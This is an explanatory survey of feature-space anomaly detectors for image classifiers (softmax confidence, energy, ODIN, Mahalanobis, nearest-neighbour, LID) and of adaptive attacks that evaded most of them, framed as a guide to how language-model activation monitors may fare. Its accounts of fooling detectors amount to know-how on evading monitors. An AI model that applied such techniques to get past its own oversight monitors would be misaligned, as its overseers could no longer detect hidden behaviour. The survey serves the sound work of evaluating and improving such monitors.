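# Feature-space anomaly detectors under adaptive attack, and what their record predicts for language-model monitors

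## What is a feature-space anomaly detector, and how is it tested?

A feature-space anomaly detector is a program that reads the numbers inside a neural network as it processes an input, and flags the input when those numbers differ from the ones normal inputs produce. Researchers built most of these detectors for image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Since 2017 they have also tested the detectors against attackers who know the detector is there. Newer monitors apply the same idea to language models, checking a model's internal activity for signs of hidden behaviour or deception. Attackers have had far longer to work on the image detectors, so their record may hint at how well the newer monitors will resist attack.

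### From pixels to probabilities

A picture enters a classifier as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, bird, truck and so on), has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. These numbers pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds an offset, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017, *BadNets*). The results are the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network's predictions on labelled examples come close to the labels.

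A network's features are the activations of an inner layer, usually the last one before the output. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two inputs can be close together as raw pixels but far apart as features, a difference that a detector can use.

The final layer uses the features to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities, where the probability of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying these logits by five raises the top probability to 0.99. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

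A network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to any class it knows. The probabilities must add up to one across the known classes, and an ordinary classifier has no class for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest differences between logits into large differences in probability. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

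A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) also helps explain this. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. As almost any input is scaled up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes linearly with the scaling factor, so the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit and confidence approaches 100%.

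Real images can't be that far from the data, because pixel values have a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. But they also measured high confidence on unfamiliar images within that range. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test photographs and 0.80 on pictures of house numbers. On noise images that the researchers had adjusted to raise confidence, the mean was 1.00. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), proves that adding one extra class can remove the problem far from the data, but this requires changing the classifier.

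### A score and a threshold

But Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, even when both are high. A simple detector can therefore flag any image on which confidence falls below a cut-off.

Other detectors have the same structure. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of such methods, describes it as a scoring function S and a threshold λ. The detector computes S(x) for an input x and flags the input if the score reaches λ. Detectors differ in the score they use. It may be a distance between the input's features and those of the training images, as in the Mahalanobis detector, or a quantity derived from the logits, as in the energy score. Many of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning that an engineer can add them to a finished network without retraining it. They therefore take little compute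 to add, but they depend on whatever features the network has learned.

An input is normal, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, divides OOD images into two groups. Near-OOD images depict different things from the training data in a similar style, while far-OOD images differ in style too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, near-OOD images are photographs of other objects, such as the bottles and apples in the related dataset CIFAR-100, and far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures or scenery.

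This division breaks down for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because almost any object resembles something in the training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how difficult they had proved for detectors, so the near-OOD images are harder partly because of how they were chosen. Zhang and colleagues also note that most test sets in the earlier literature belong in the far-OOD group, which suggests that earlier tests were easier than the detectors' scores implied.

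A change of style alone does not always make an image anomalous. In their stricter tests, Zhang and colleagues count a blurred photograph of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose a detector scores ten images, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. The five normal images score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. The five OOD images score 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

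The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, and it depends on the threshold. If the detector flags everything scoring 5 or more, it catches all five OOD images but also flags the normal image that scored 7, so the false-alarm rate is 1 in 5, or 20%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random anomalous input scores as more anomalous than a random normal one. The ten images make 25 such pairs, and the OOD image scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, OOD images scoring 5 and 6 are paired with a normal image scoring 7. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 0.92. A perfect detector would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

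FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that get through when the threshold is set to let through 95% of normal inputs. With only five normal images, all five have to get through, so the threshold must be just above 7. The OOD images that scored 5 and 6 also get through, so FPR@95 is 40%.

So a detector can have a respectable AUROC and still let through two anomalies in five. This also happens in real tests. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) measured the plain confidence detector on one CIFAR-10 network, with small ImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs. The detector's AUROC was 0.953, yet it let through 34.7% of the OOD images at the 95% setting. The paper's own method, ODIN, cut that to 4.3%. More recently, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, found that detectors including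 Mahalanobis distance had a useful AUROC on some kinds of anomaly but weak results at a fixed threshold.

Papers differ in what they call a "false positive", which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Liang and colleagues treat normal images as the positives, so their false positives are OOD images that the detector accepted as normal. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD images as the positives, so its false positives are normal images that raised an alarm. The threshold must then catch 95% of the anomalies. In the invented example, this lowers the threshold to 5, and the only normal image wrongly flagged is the one that scored 7. The same ten scores now give a "false positive rate at 95%" of 20% instead of 40%.

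Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, complain that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions of the positive class without comment. Both are still in use. Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive, while *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts normal ones. The choice does not affect AUROC, at least, because swapping the labels leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

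None of these measures reflects how rare anomalies are. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches every attack at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It still raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it catches. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend that evaluations of attack detectors report at least the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, a much more demanding measure than AUROC.

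The data used to tune the detector also matters. Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings separately for each OOD collection, using 1,000 images held out from that collection. They report that the choice of tuning images makes little difference. In real use, however, designers don't have a sample of the OOD inputs in advance, and Zhang and colleagues require tuning images whose categories do not appear in the test.

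### Three things to catch

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only one use of these detectors. It is the easiest to reason about because nobody is trying to get an unfamiliar image past the detector. Such an image, like a photograph of an apple given to a CIFAR-10 classifier, arrives by accident.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes an image that the network classifies correctly and changes it slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why tiny changes are enough. Suppose the network computes a weighted sum over n pixel values, with weights of average absolute value m. Shifting every pixel value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the sum by ε × m × n. With thousands of pixel values, this change can be large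 even when ε is small.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with training so that the network behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. Gu and colleagues built a street-sign classifier whose accuracy on clean signs was less than 1% below that of an honestly trained network, but which could be made to misclassify a stop sign by sticking a yellow Post-it note on it. They distinguish backdoors, which the trainer puts there, from adversarial examples, which they describe as bugs in an honestly trained network. In their threat model, the attacker can change the training procedure freely or even set the weights by hand. This is a problem for a feature-space detector, because the attacker has influenced the features it uses.

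### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A test against adversarial examples must limit how much the attacker can change an image, or the attacker could swap in a different one. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this budget on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Other budgets limit the total change across the image instead of the change to each value.

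The standard attack within this budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and starts from a random point within the budget. The gradient of the loss gives the direction to change each pixel value so that the loss rises fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, pulls back any value that is now outside the budget, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues' strongest PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took 20 steps, each changing every value by 2/255.

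Nothing ties PGD to the classifier's loss. A detector's score is also something computed from the pixels, and if it has a usable gradient the attacker can add it to the loss and search for an image that gets the wrong label *and* a normal-looking score. Whether the attacker does so depends on what the attacker knows, and Carlini and Wagner, who used this approach to test ten detectors, distinguish three levels:

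| Level | What the attacker knows | How the attack works |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge | Nothing about the detector, not even that it exists | Attack the classifier alone |
| Limited knowledge | The type of detector and how its owner trained it, but not the trained detector or the exact training data | Train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and hope the result carries over |
| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the detector's parameters | Attack the classifier and the detector together |

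A zero-knowledge attack is oblivious, and a detector that fails against it needs no further testing. Limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attacks are adaptive, because the attacker designs them to fool the detector too. The limited-knowledge test is informative only when a detector withstands the zero-knowledge attack but fails against the perfect-knowledge one, since it then shows whether keeping the detector secret would have helped.

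Papers have used the word "adaptive" loosely. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reserves it for an attack built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the defenders then change their design, the attacker has to start again against the new one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers often tested their own defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without working out how to adjust it. The paper argues that no automatic procedure can adapt an attack to a new defence, so how convincing a detector's good result against an "adaptive" attack is depends on how much effort went into the attack.

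## How do the Mahalanobis, energy and related scores work?

A post-hoc detector can compute its score from a classifier's logits or from the features that the network uses to compute them. *SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) divides existing detectors in much the same way. The final layer of a CIFAR-10 network may reduce 512 features to ten logits. This discards a lot of information about the image, some of which is useful for detecting anomalies.

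### Scores that read the logits

The simplest score is the network's confidence, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, also called the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_1, z_2 and so on are the logits for the input x. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. Logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10) therefore both give the first class a probability of 0.9999.

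The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, keeps the overall level of the logits:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to the negative of that logit. It is about −10 for (10, 0, 0) and about −20 for (20, 10, 10). High energy counts as anomalous, so the first input now looks more suspicious than the second. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit, and adding that logit removes the difference between the two inputs.

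Liu and colleagues report that their network, trained on CIFAR-10, had nearly the same confidence on a CIFAR-10 test photograph (1.0) as on a picture of a house number (0.99). The energies differed more, at −11.19 for the photograph and −7.11 for the house number.

Liu and colleagues argue that unfamiliar images should have high energy because training raises the logit of the correct class, which lowers the energy of images like the training data. They conclude that energy tracks how probable an input is. This second step is weaker, because the usual training loss does not make the level of the logits depend on the density of the data. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is the same for logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10), even though the second set has lower energy. Whether energy tracks density in practice has to be settled by experiment.

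Across six out-of-distribution datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR@95 of a CIFAR-10 network from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell slightly on textures and house numbers.

ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, keeps the softmax but changes it in two ways. First, it divides every logit by a temperature T, often 1,000, before computing the probabilities:

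S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

To see why this helps, suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, while an unfamiliar picture has logits of 6, 3 and 3. At T = 1 the dog gets a confidence of 0.88 and the unfamiliar picture gets 0.91, which is the wrong order. The dog's confidence is lower because dogs look like cats, so the cat logit is also high. At T = 1,000 the confidences are 0.3347 and 0.3340. The dog's is now slightly higher, and a detector with a well-placed threshold needs only the right order. At a high temperature the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar picture. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in real logits, with the benefit levelling off above a temperature of about 100.

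ODIN's second change is to the image itself. Before computing the final score, the detector shifts every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. Shifting the pixels to raise confidence is the reverse of an adversarial attack, which shifts them to lower confidence in the right answer. This works as a detector because confidence is more sensitive to the pixels on normal images than on most unfamiliar ones, so the same small shift raises the scores of normal images more.

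### The Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, went back to the features. To set up their detector, an engineer runs the training images through the finished network and records the features f(x) of each one. Averaging the features within each class k gives a class mean, μ_k. The engineer then subtracts from each image's features the mean of its own class, and uses what is left to compute a covariance matrix C:

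C = (1/N) Σ_i (f(x_i) − μ_(y_i)) (f(x_i) − μ_(y_i))ᵀ

N is the number of training images and y_i is the label of image i. The matrix describes how much each feature varies around its class mean and which features vary together. All classes share one matrix.

For a new input, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keeps the smallest:

d_k(x) = (f(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_k)

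score(x) = min_k d_k(x)

A large score means the input is far from every class. Multiplying by the inverse of C gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images hardly vary.

For example, suppose there are two features, and one class has its mean at (0, 0) and another at (8, 0). Within each class, the first feature has variance 4, the second has variance 0.25, and the two vary independently. The squared distance is then the squared difference in the first feature divided by 4, plus the squared difference in the second divided by 0.25.

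The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both two units from the first mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances from it are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The squared distances to the second class are larger, at 9 and 32, so the scores are 1 and 16. If the features of each class followed a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), about 61% of the images in the first class would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), and only about one in 3,000 would have a larger one than (0, 2).

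Lee and colleagues added two refinements. One is a pre-processing step like ODIN's, in which the detector shifts each pixel value slightly in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean, then measures the distance again. The other is to compute the score at several depths in the network, with separate means and a separate covariance matrix for each layer, and add the results:

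total(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ · score_ℓ(x)

The weight α_ℓ sets how much layer ℓ contributes to the score. Weighting the layers can help a good deal, because early layers can be better at detecting some kinds of anomaly. But Lee and colleagues found the weights by training a small classifier on labelled examples of both normal and anomalous inputs, whereas the plain distance requires only normal training images.

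### Why Gaussian classes lead to a softmax

Lee and colleagues didn't pick this distance arbitrarily. They argued that a softmax classifier is what one would get if the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance. The derivation is short. For Gaussian classes, the probability of class k given the features is proportional to β_k exp(−d_k/2), where β_k is how common the class is. Writing f for f(x) and multiplying out the distance gives:

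−d_k/2 = −½ fᵀC⁻¹f + μ_kᵀC⁻¹f − ½ μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how a final layer computes a logit. The weights are C⁻¹μ_k and the constant is −½ μ_kᵀC⁻¹μ_k + log β_k. If each class had its own covariance matrix, the first term would not cancel and the logits would not be linear in the features.

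This shows that Gaussian features lead to a softmax, but a softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features, because many other distributions also lead to one. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" follow a Gaussian distribution. *A Theoretical Analysis of Logistic Regression and Bayesian Classifiers* (2021) derives the logistic form, the two-class version of softmax, for the whole exponential family of distributions, and credits the result to work from 1975.

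Suppose the second feature in the two-feature example is equally likely to be −0.5 or 0.5 in both classes, and never takes any other value. Its mean is still 0 and its variance is still 0.25, so the detector doesn't change, and neither does the ideal classifier. Yet the detector gives its best possible score to an input whose second feature is 0, a value that no normal image has.

Real features depart from the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the hypothesis that they are Gaussian. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more, both within and between classes, than the fitted Gaussians would predict. To correct for this, they rescale every feature vector to the same length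 before computing the means and covariance.

The assumption that all classes share one covariance is also doubtful. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, point out that a softmax classifier separates classes largely by the direction of their feature vectors. Each class is therefore stretched along its own direction from the origin, and a single covariance matrix can't describe them all.

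Kamoi and Kobayashi argue that the Mahalanobis detector works because it relies on information that the classifier hardly uses. In the two-feature example with equally common classes, the logits are 0 and 2f_1 − 8, where f_1 is the first feature, so the second feature has no effect on the classifier's output. The classifier is 98% confident at (2, 0) and 99.97% confident at (0, 2), even though the Mahalanobis detector scores (0, 2) as much more anomalous.

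Something similar happens in a real network. Kamoi and Kobayashi converted the 512 features of a CIFAR-10 classifier into 512 uncorrelated directions, ordered by how much normal images vary along each. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then Σ_i y_i²/λ_i, where y_i is the difference from the mean along direction i and λ_i is the variance along it. A classifier using only the nine directions with the most variance was 94.1% accurate, the same as one using all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing.

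The low-variance directions mattered most for detection. With house numbers as the OOD images, a Mahalanobis score built from those directions alone had an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.939 for the full score and 0.881 for the nine highest-variance directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried ignoring the classes and measuring the distance to a single overall mean, which scored 0.939 too. Class information did help when they tested a CIFAR-100 network on images from an attack called DeepFool, where the AUROC was 0.853 with classes and 0.735 without them.

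I would not lean too hard on one network and one OOD collection, but the finding does undercut the original rationale.

 

Recent papers still use the same class means and shared covariance. *MahaVar* (2026) uses them to measure how much an input's distances to the class means vary. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares the original distance with the class-free version and with relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the original distance minus the class-free one.

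### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Sun and colleagues avoid the Gaussian assumption by keeping the training features themselves. Their detector rescales each feature vector to length 1, giving z = f(x)/‖f(x)‖, and stores the result for every training image. The score of a new input x* is its distance to the k-th closest stored vector:

r_k(x*) = ‖z* − z_(k)‖

For CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbor detector used k = 50 and 50,000 stored vectors. In the coin-toss example, a detector of this kind could detect that no training image has a second feature near 0. The method also avoids inverting a covariance matrix, which can be numerically unstable.

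Sun and colleagues compared the five scores on one CIFAR-10 network. The figures are FPR@95, so lower is better.

| Score | Reads | House numbers | Scenes (Places365) | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Logits | 59.7% | 62.5% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | Logits | 53.8% | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Energy | Logits | 54.4% | 42.8% | 38.0% |
| Mahalanobis | Features | 9.2% | 83.5% | 37.9% |
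| Nearest neighbour | Features | 28.0% | 47.8% | 29.2% |

Mahalanobis, energy and ODIN have almost the same average, but Mahalanobis varied enormously between datasets. It was the best of the five on house numbers and the worst on scenes, so a test on house numbers alone would have made it look far better than the others.

The ranking can also flip when the normal data changes. Wisell and Sekeh applied several scores to one image encoder, a network that turns pictures into features. With everyday photographs as the normal data and nature photographs as the anomalies, energy had an AUROC of 0.985 and Mahalanobis 0.931. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with some tissue types held out as anomalies, Mahalanobis fell to 0.796 and energy to 0.436. An AUROC below 0.5 means the energy score tended to rate normal tissue as more anomalous than the held-out types.

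### What Lee and colleagues reported in 2018

The best-known result for the Mahalanobis detector uses images of house numbers as the anomalies. Lee and colleagues set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images and measured the share of house-number images it rejected. The softmax baseline rejected 32.47% and the full Mahalanobis method rejected 96.42%, so the share wrongly accepted (FPR@95) fell from 67.5% to 3.6%.

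Most of the improvement came from the refinements. The plain distance rejected 54.51% of the house numbers, compared with 86.55% for ODIN. Pre-processing raised the figure to 92.26%, and combining layers without pre-processing raised it to 91.45%.

Lee and colleagues tuned the settings for those refinements on a sample of the same house-number images that the detector would later be tested on. They also tried tuning without any OOD images, using adversarial examples from a simple one-step attack called FGSM instead. The rejection rate then dropped from 96.4% to 75.8%, and for a CIFAR-100 network from 91.9% to 41.9%. The headline figure therefore depended on tuning on the kind of OOD images used in the test, although other pairings showed much smaller drops and the Mahalanobis method still beat ODIN tuned in the same way.

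Kamoi and Kobayashi later found a starker case. On a CIFAR-100 network, a Mahalanobis detector tuned on pictures of scenes detected such pictures with an AUROC of 0.982. When the detector was tuned on house numbers instead, its AUROC on the scenes fell to 0.434, which is worse than guessing.

Lee and colleagues also claimed success against adversarial examples, including those from an attack that Carlini and Wagner devised. In their introduction, they report catching 95.8% of attack images while accepting 95% of normal ones, up from 82.9% for the best earlier detector. In their results section, they instead report the improvement as a rise in AUROC from 0.822 to 0.958, with a slightly different starting point. The AUROC version matches their full table of results and is the weaker claim.

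These attacks were oblivious, so the results say little about an attacker who knows the detector is there.

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues do consider such an attacker, with full access to the classifier, the class means and the covariance matrix. They searched for images that minimised the Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class, first at the last inner layer only and then at several layers. The resulting images looked like random noise, and the classifier assigned them to the chosen class. The Mahalanobis detector still separated them from real test images better than the other detectors did, and Lee and colleagues concluded that it was robust to these attacks.

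That was a narrow test. The search minimised the distance but left out the pre-processing step, which Lee and colleagues found very useful for catching these images. An attacker who accounted for it might have done better. More importantly, the appendix contains no attack that slightly changes a real photograph to fool both the classifier and the detector at once, the kind Carlini and Wagner had used against ten other detectors the year before.

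## Did detectors of adversarial images survive attackers who knew about them?

Almost none did. Four re-evaluations between 2017 and 2021 covered twenty published detectors, and in every case the attackers found inputs that both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. A few detectors made attacks noticeably harder. A 2022 theorem gives a reason to expect this pattern.

### Ten detectors in 2017

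Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. They tested them on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their attack picks a wrong class t and looks for the smallest change to an image x that makes the network answer t. It does this by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( max_(i≠t) z_i − z_t , −κ )

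The first term is the squared distance between the altered image x′ and the original, which is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The second term falls as the logit of class t rises relative to the others, and stops falling once class t leads by κ. The attacker finds the constant c by trial. With κ = 0 the image ends up barely inside the wrong class, while a larger κ moves it further inside and produces a "high-confidence" adversarial example.

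An attacker who can change an image without limit can nearly always succeed eventually, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of a detector. It is more useful to measure how much more the attacker has to change the image when the detector is present.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even against attackers with zero knowledge of the detector. Against attackers with perfect knowledge, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped substantially but only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner also tried limited-knowledge attacks where the test was informative, and those attacks evaded the detectors too.

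One of the detectors added an extra class, "adversarial", to the classifier and retrained the network on attack images. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of oblivious attacks. But the extra class is only another logit, so an attacker can run the ordinary attack on the retrained network. That attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26. Hiding the network's parameters barely helped. An attacker who trained a substitute on separate data succeeded 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defence.

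A similar detector was a separate network with its own output D(x), positive for "adversarial" and negative for "normal". To attack both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner glued them into a single classifier with one extra logit:

z_extra = (D(x) + 1) · max_i z_i

If D(x) is positive, the extra logit is the largest and the combined classifier labels the image adversarial. If D(x) is negative, it outputs the original network's top class. Any image that the combined classifier puts in class t has therefore fooled both networks. This attack also succeeded every time on MNIST, at an average distance of 2.31.

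Three of the ten read the network's inner layers, which makes them the closest relatives of the Mahalanobis detector.

The simplest of these attached a small detection network to an inner layer. It caught 99% of attacks made with older, cruder methods. Against the stronger attack, which still didn't account for the detector, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% at a false-alarm rate of 28%. An adaptive attacker evaded it completely by moving CIFAR-10 images an average distance of 0.227 instead of 0.169. This change was 34% larger but still invisible to a person.

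Another detector analyzed the activations of successive layers using principal component analysis (PCA), which re-expresses data along the directions in which it varies most. Each layer had a simple classifier, and the detector accepted an image only if all the classifiers did. Its designers had reported that the first classifier caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. The detector failed a re-test on CIFAR-10 even without an adaptive attack. The first classifier caught 56% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 40%. False alarms also accumulated across layers because any classifier could reject an image, and the complete detector rejected 98% of normal images.

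The third, kernel density estimation, scores an image by how close its features f(x) are to those of training images in the class the network chose:

KDE(x) = average over training images s of exp( −‖f(x) − f(s)‖² / σ² )

The detector treats a low density as suspicious, and the setting σ controls how quickly a training image's influence on that density fades with distance. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed because 80% of adversarial examples had a higher density than the images they came from. On MNIST it worked against attackers who didn't know about it. To evade it there, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the attack that disappeared once an image's density exceeded that of half the training images. The average distance from the original image rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing the change. An attacker who estimated the density from only a separate 5% of the data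 did just as well.

This was the best result for any feature-reading detector, and it came on the easiest dataset.

The detector that held up best overall ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off a random part of the activations each time (a technique called dropout), and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images in the first adaptive attack, which used the glued-together classifier. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to their own loss function. The uncertainty score depended on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. They switched to attacking many fixed random versions of the network at once, and success rose to 98%. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have sincerely reported that the detector resisted adaptive attack.

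Dropout still made the attack harder, increasing the required distance on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, though the changes stayed invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken. They also described its MNIST distance of 3.68 as the largest for any of the defences, but their own figure for kernel density is larger.

Some of the detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. One applied PCA to the pixels and detected adversarial digits by their unusual components along low-variance directions. In MNIST, those directions consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black and which ordinary attacks brighten slightly. An attacker can therefore evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that nobody had yet found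 a property that separates adversarial images from normal ones in general.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The next prominent candidate for such a property was the spacing of an image's neighbours in feature space, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) studied in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

The volume of a ball in m dimensions grows in proportion to the m-th power of its radius. Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten. If data fill the space around a point evenly, the number of neighbours grows at the same rate, so the spacing of the neighbours gives an estimate of the dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is that estimate. With r_i as the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours,

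LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k) ]

A point with four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7. If the distances are 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the LID is about 8.5. In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the neighbours are at similar distances from the point.

Ma and colleagues expected adversarial images to have a high LID. Normal images vary in a limited number of ways, so they lie near low-dimensional sheets in the space of all possible images. An attack can change every pixel separately, which pushes the image off its sheet in a direction in which normal images hardly vary. The altered image's neighbours then come from several sheets, which together span more dimensions than any one sheet.

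Their detector computed the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 training images for CIFAR-10. A logistic regression, trained on labelled normal, noisy and adversarial images, then used these values to classify whether an image was adversarial. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of 0.989, compared with 0.914 for kernel density.

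Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that added the LID score to the quantity the attacker minimises. The attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images when the detector used only the layer before the softmax, and on every image when it used all layers. But they said that their main aim was to characterise adversarial examples, not to offer a defence, and that they had not tuned the attacks to be as strong as possible.

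*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defeated the detector by attacking the classifier alone, with the confidence setting κ raised. When each pixel value could change by at most 0.015 (about 4/255), the classifier's accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of the adversarial images as normal, compared with 98% of untouched ones. The paper's summary of results instead lists 5% accuracy at a larger limit of 0.031, but either figure means that the detector gave almost no protection.

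The oblivious attack succeeded where the adaptive one had failed because the adaptive search was following a misleading gradient. At each step it adjusted the distances to the image's current nearest neighbours, although a better position might have had a different set of neighbours, so it got stuck. The adaptive attack's reported failure rate, near 100%, also showed that the search was broken, because the attack had no limit on how far it could change an image. Given unlimited changes, an attacker can in principle turn a dog into a real photograph of a truck, which no detector should flag.

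The oblivious attack didn't involve this kind of search, so it couldn't get stuck in the same way. The detector had learned from examples with κ = 0, which lie just across the boundary between two classes, where neighbours from different classes mix. High-confidence examples lie deeper inside the wrong class, so their features probably resemble those of ordinary members of that class, though neither group measured this directly.

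Training the detector on high-confidence examples did not fix it. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that detection fell as confidence rose, even when they trained the detector on the same attack at the same confidence as in the test. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89% of the images at κ = 0, 65% at κ = 10 and 40% at κ = 40, and AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.83. When they trained it on a mixture of all the confidence levels, it caught less than 45% at every level, including κ = 0.

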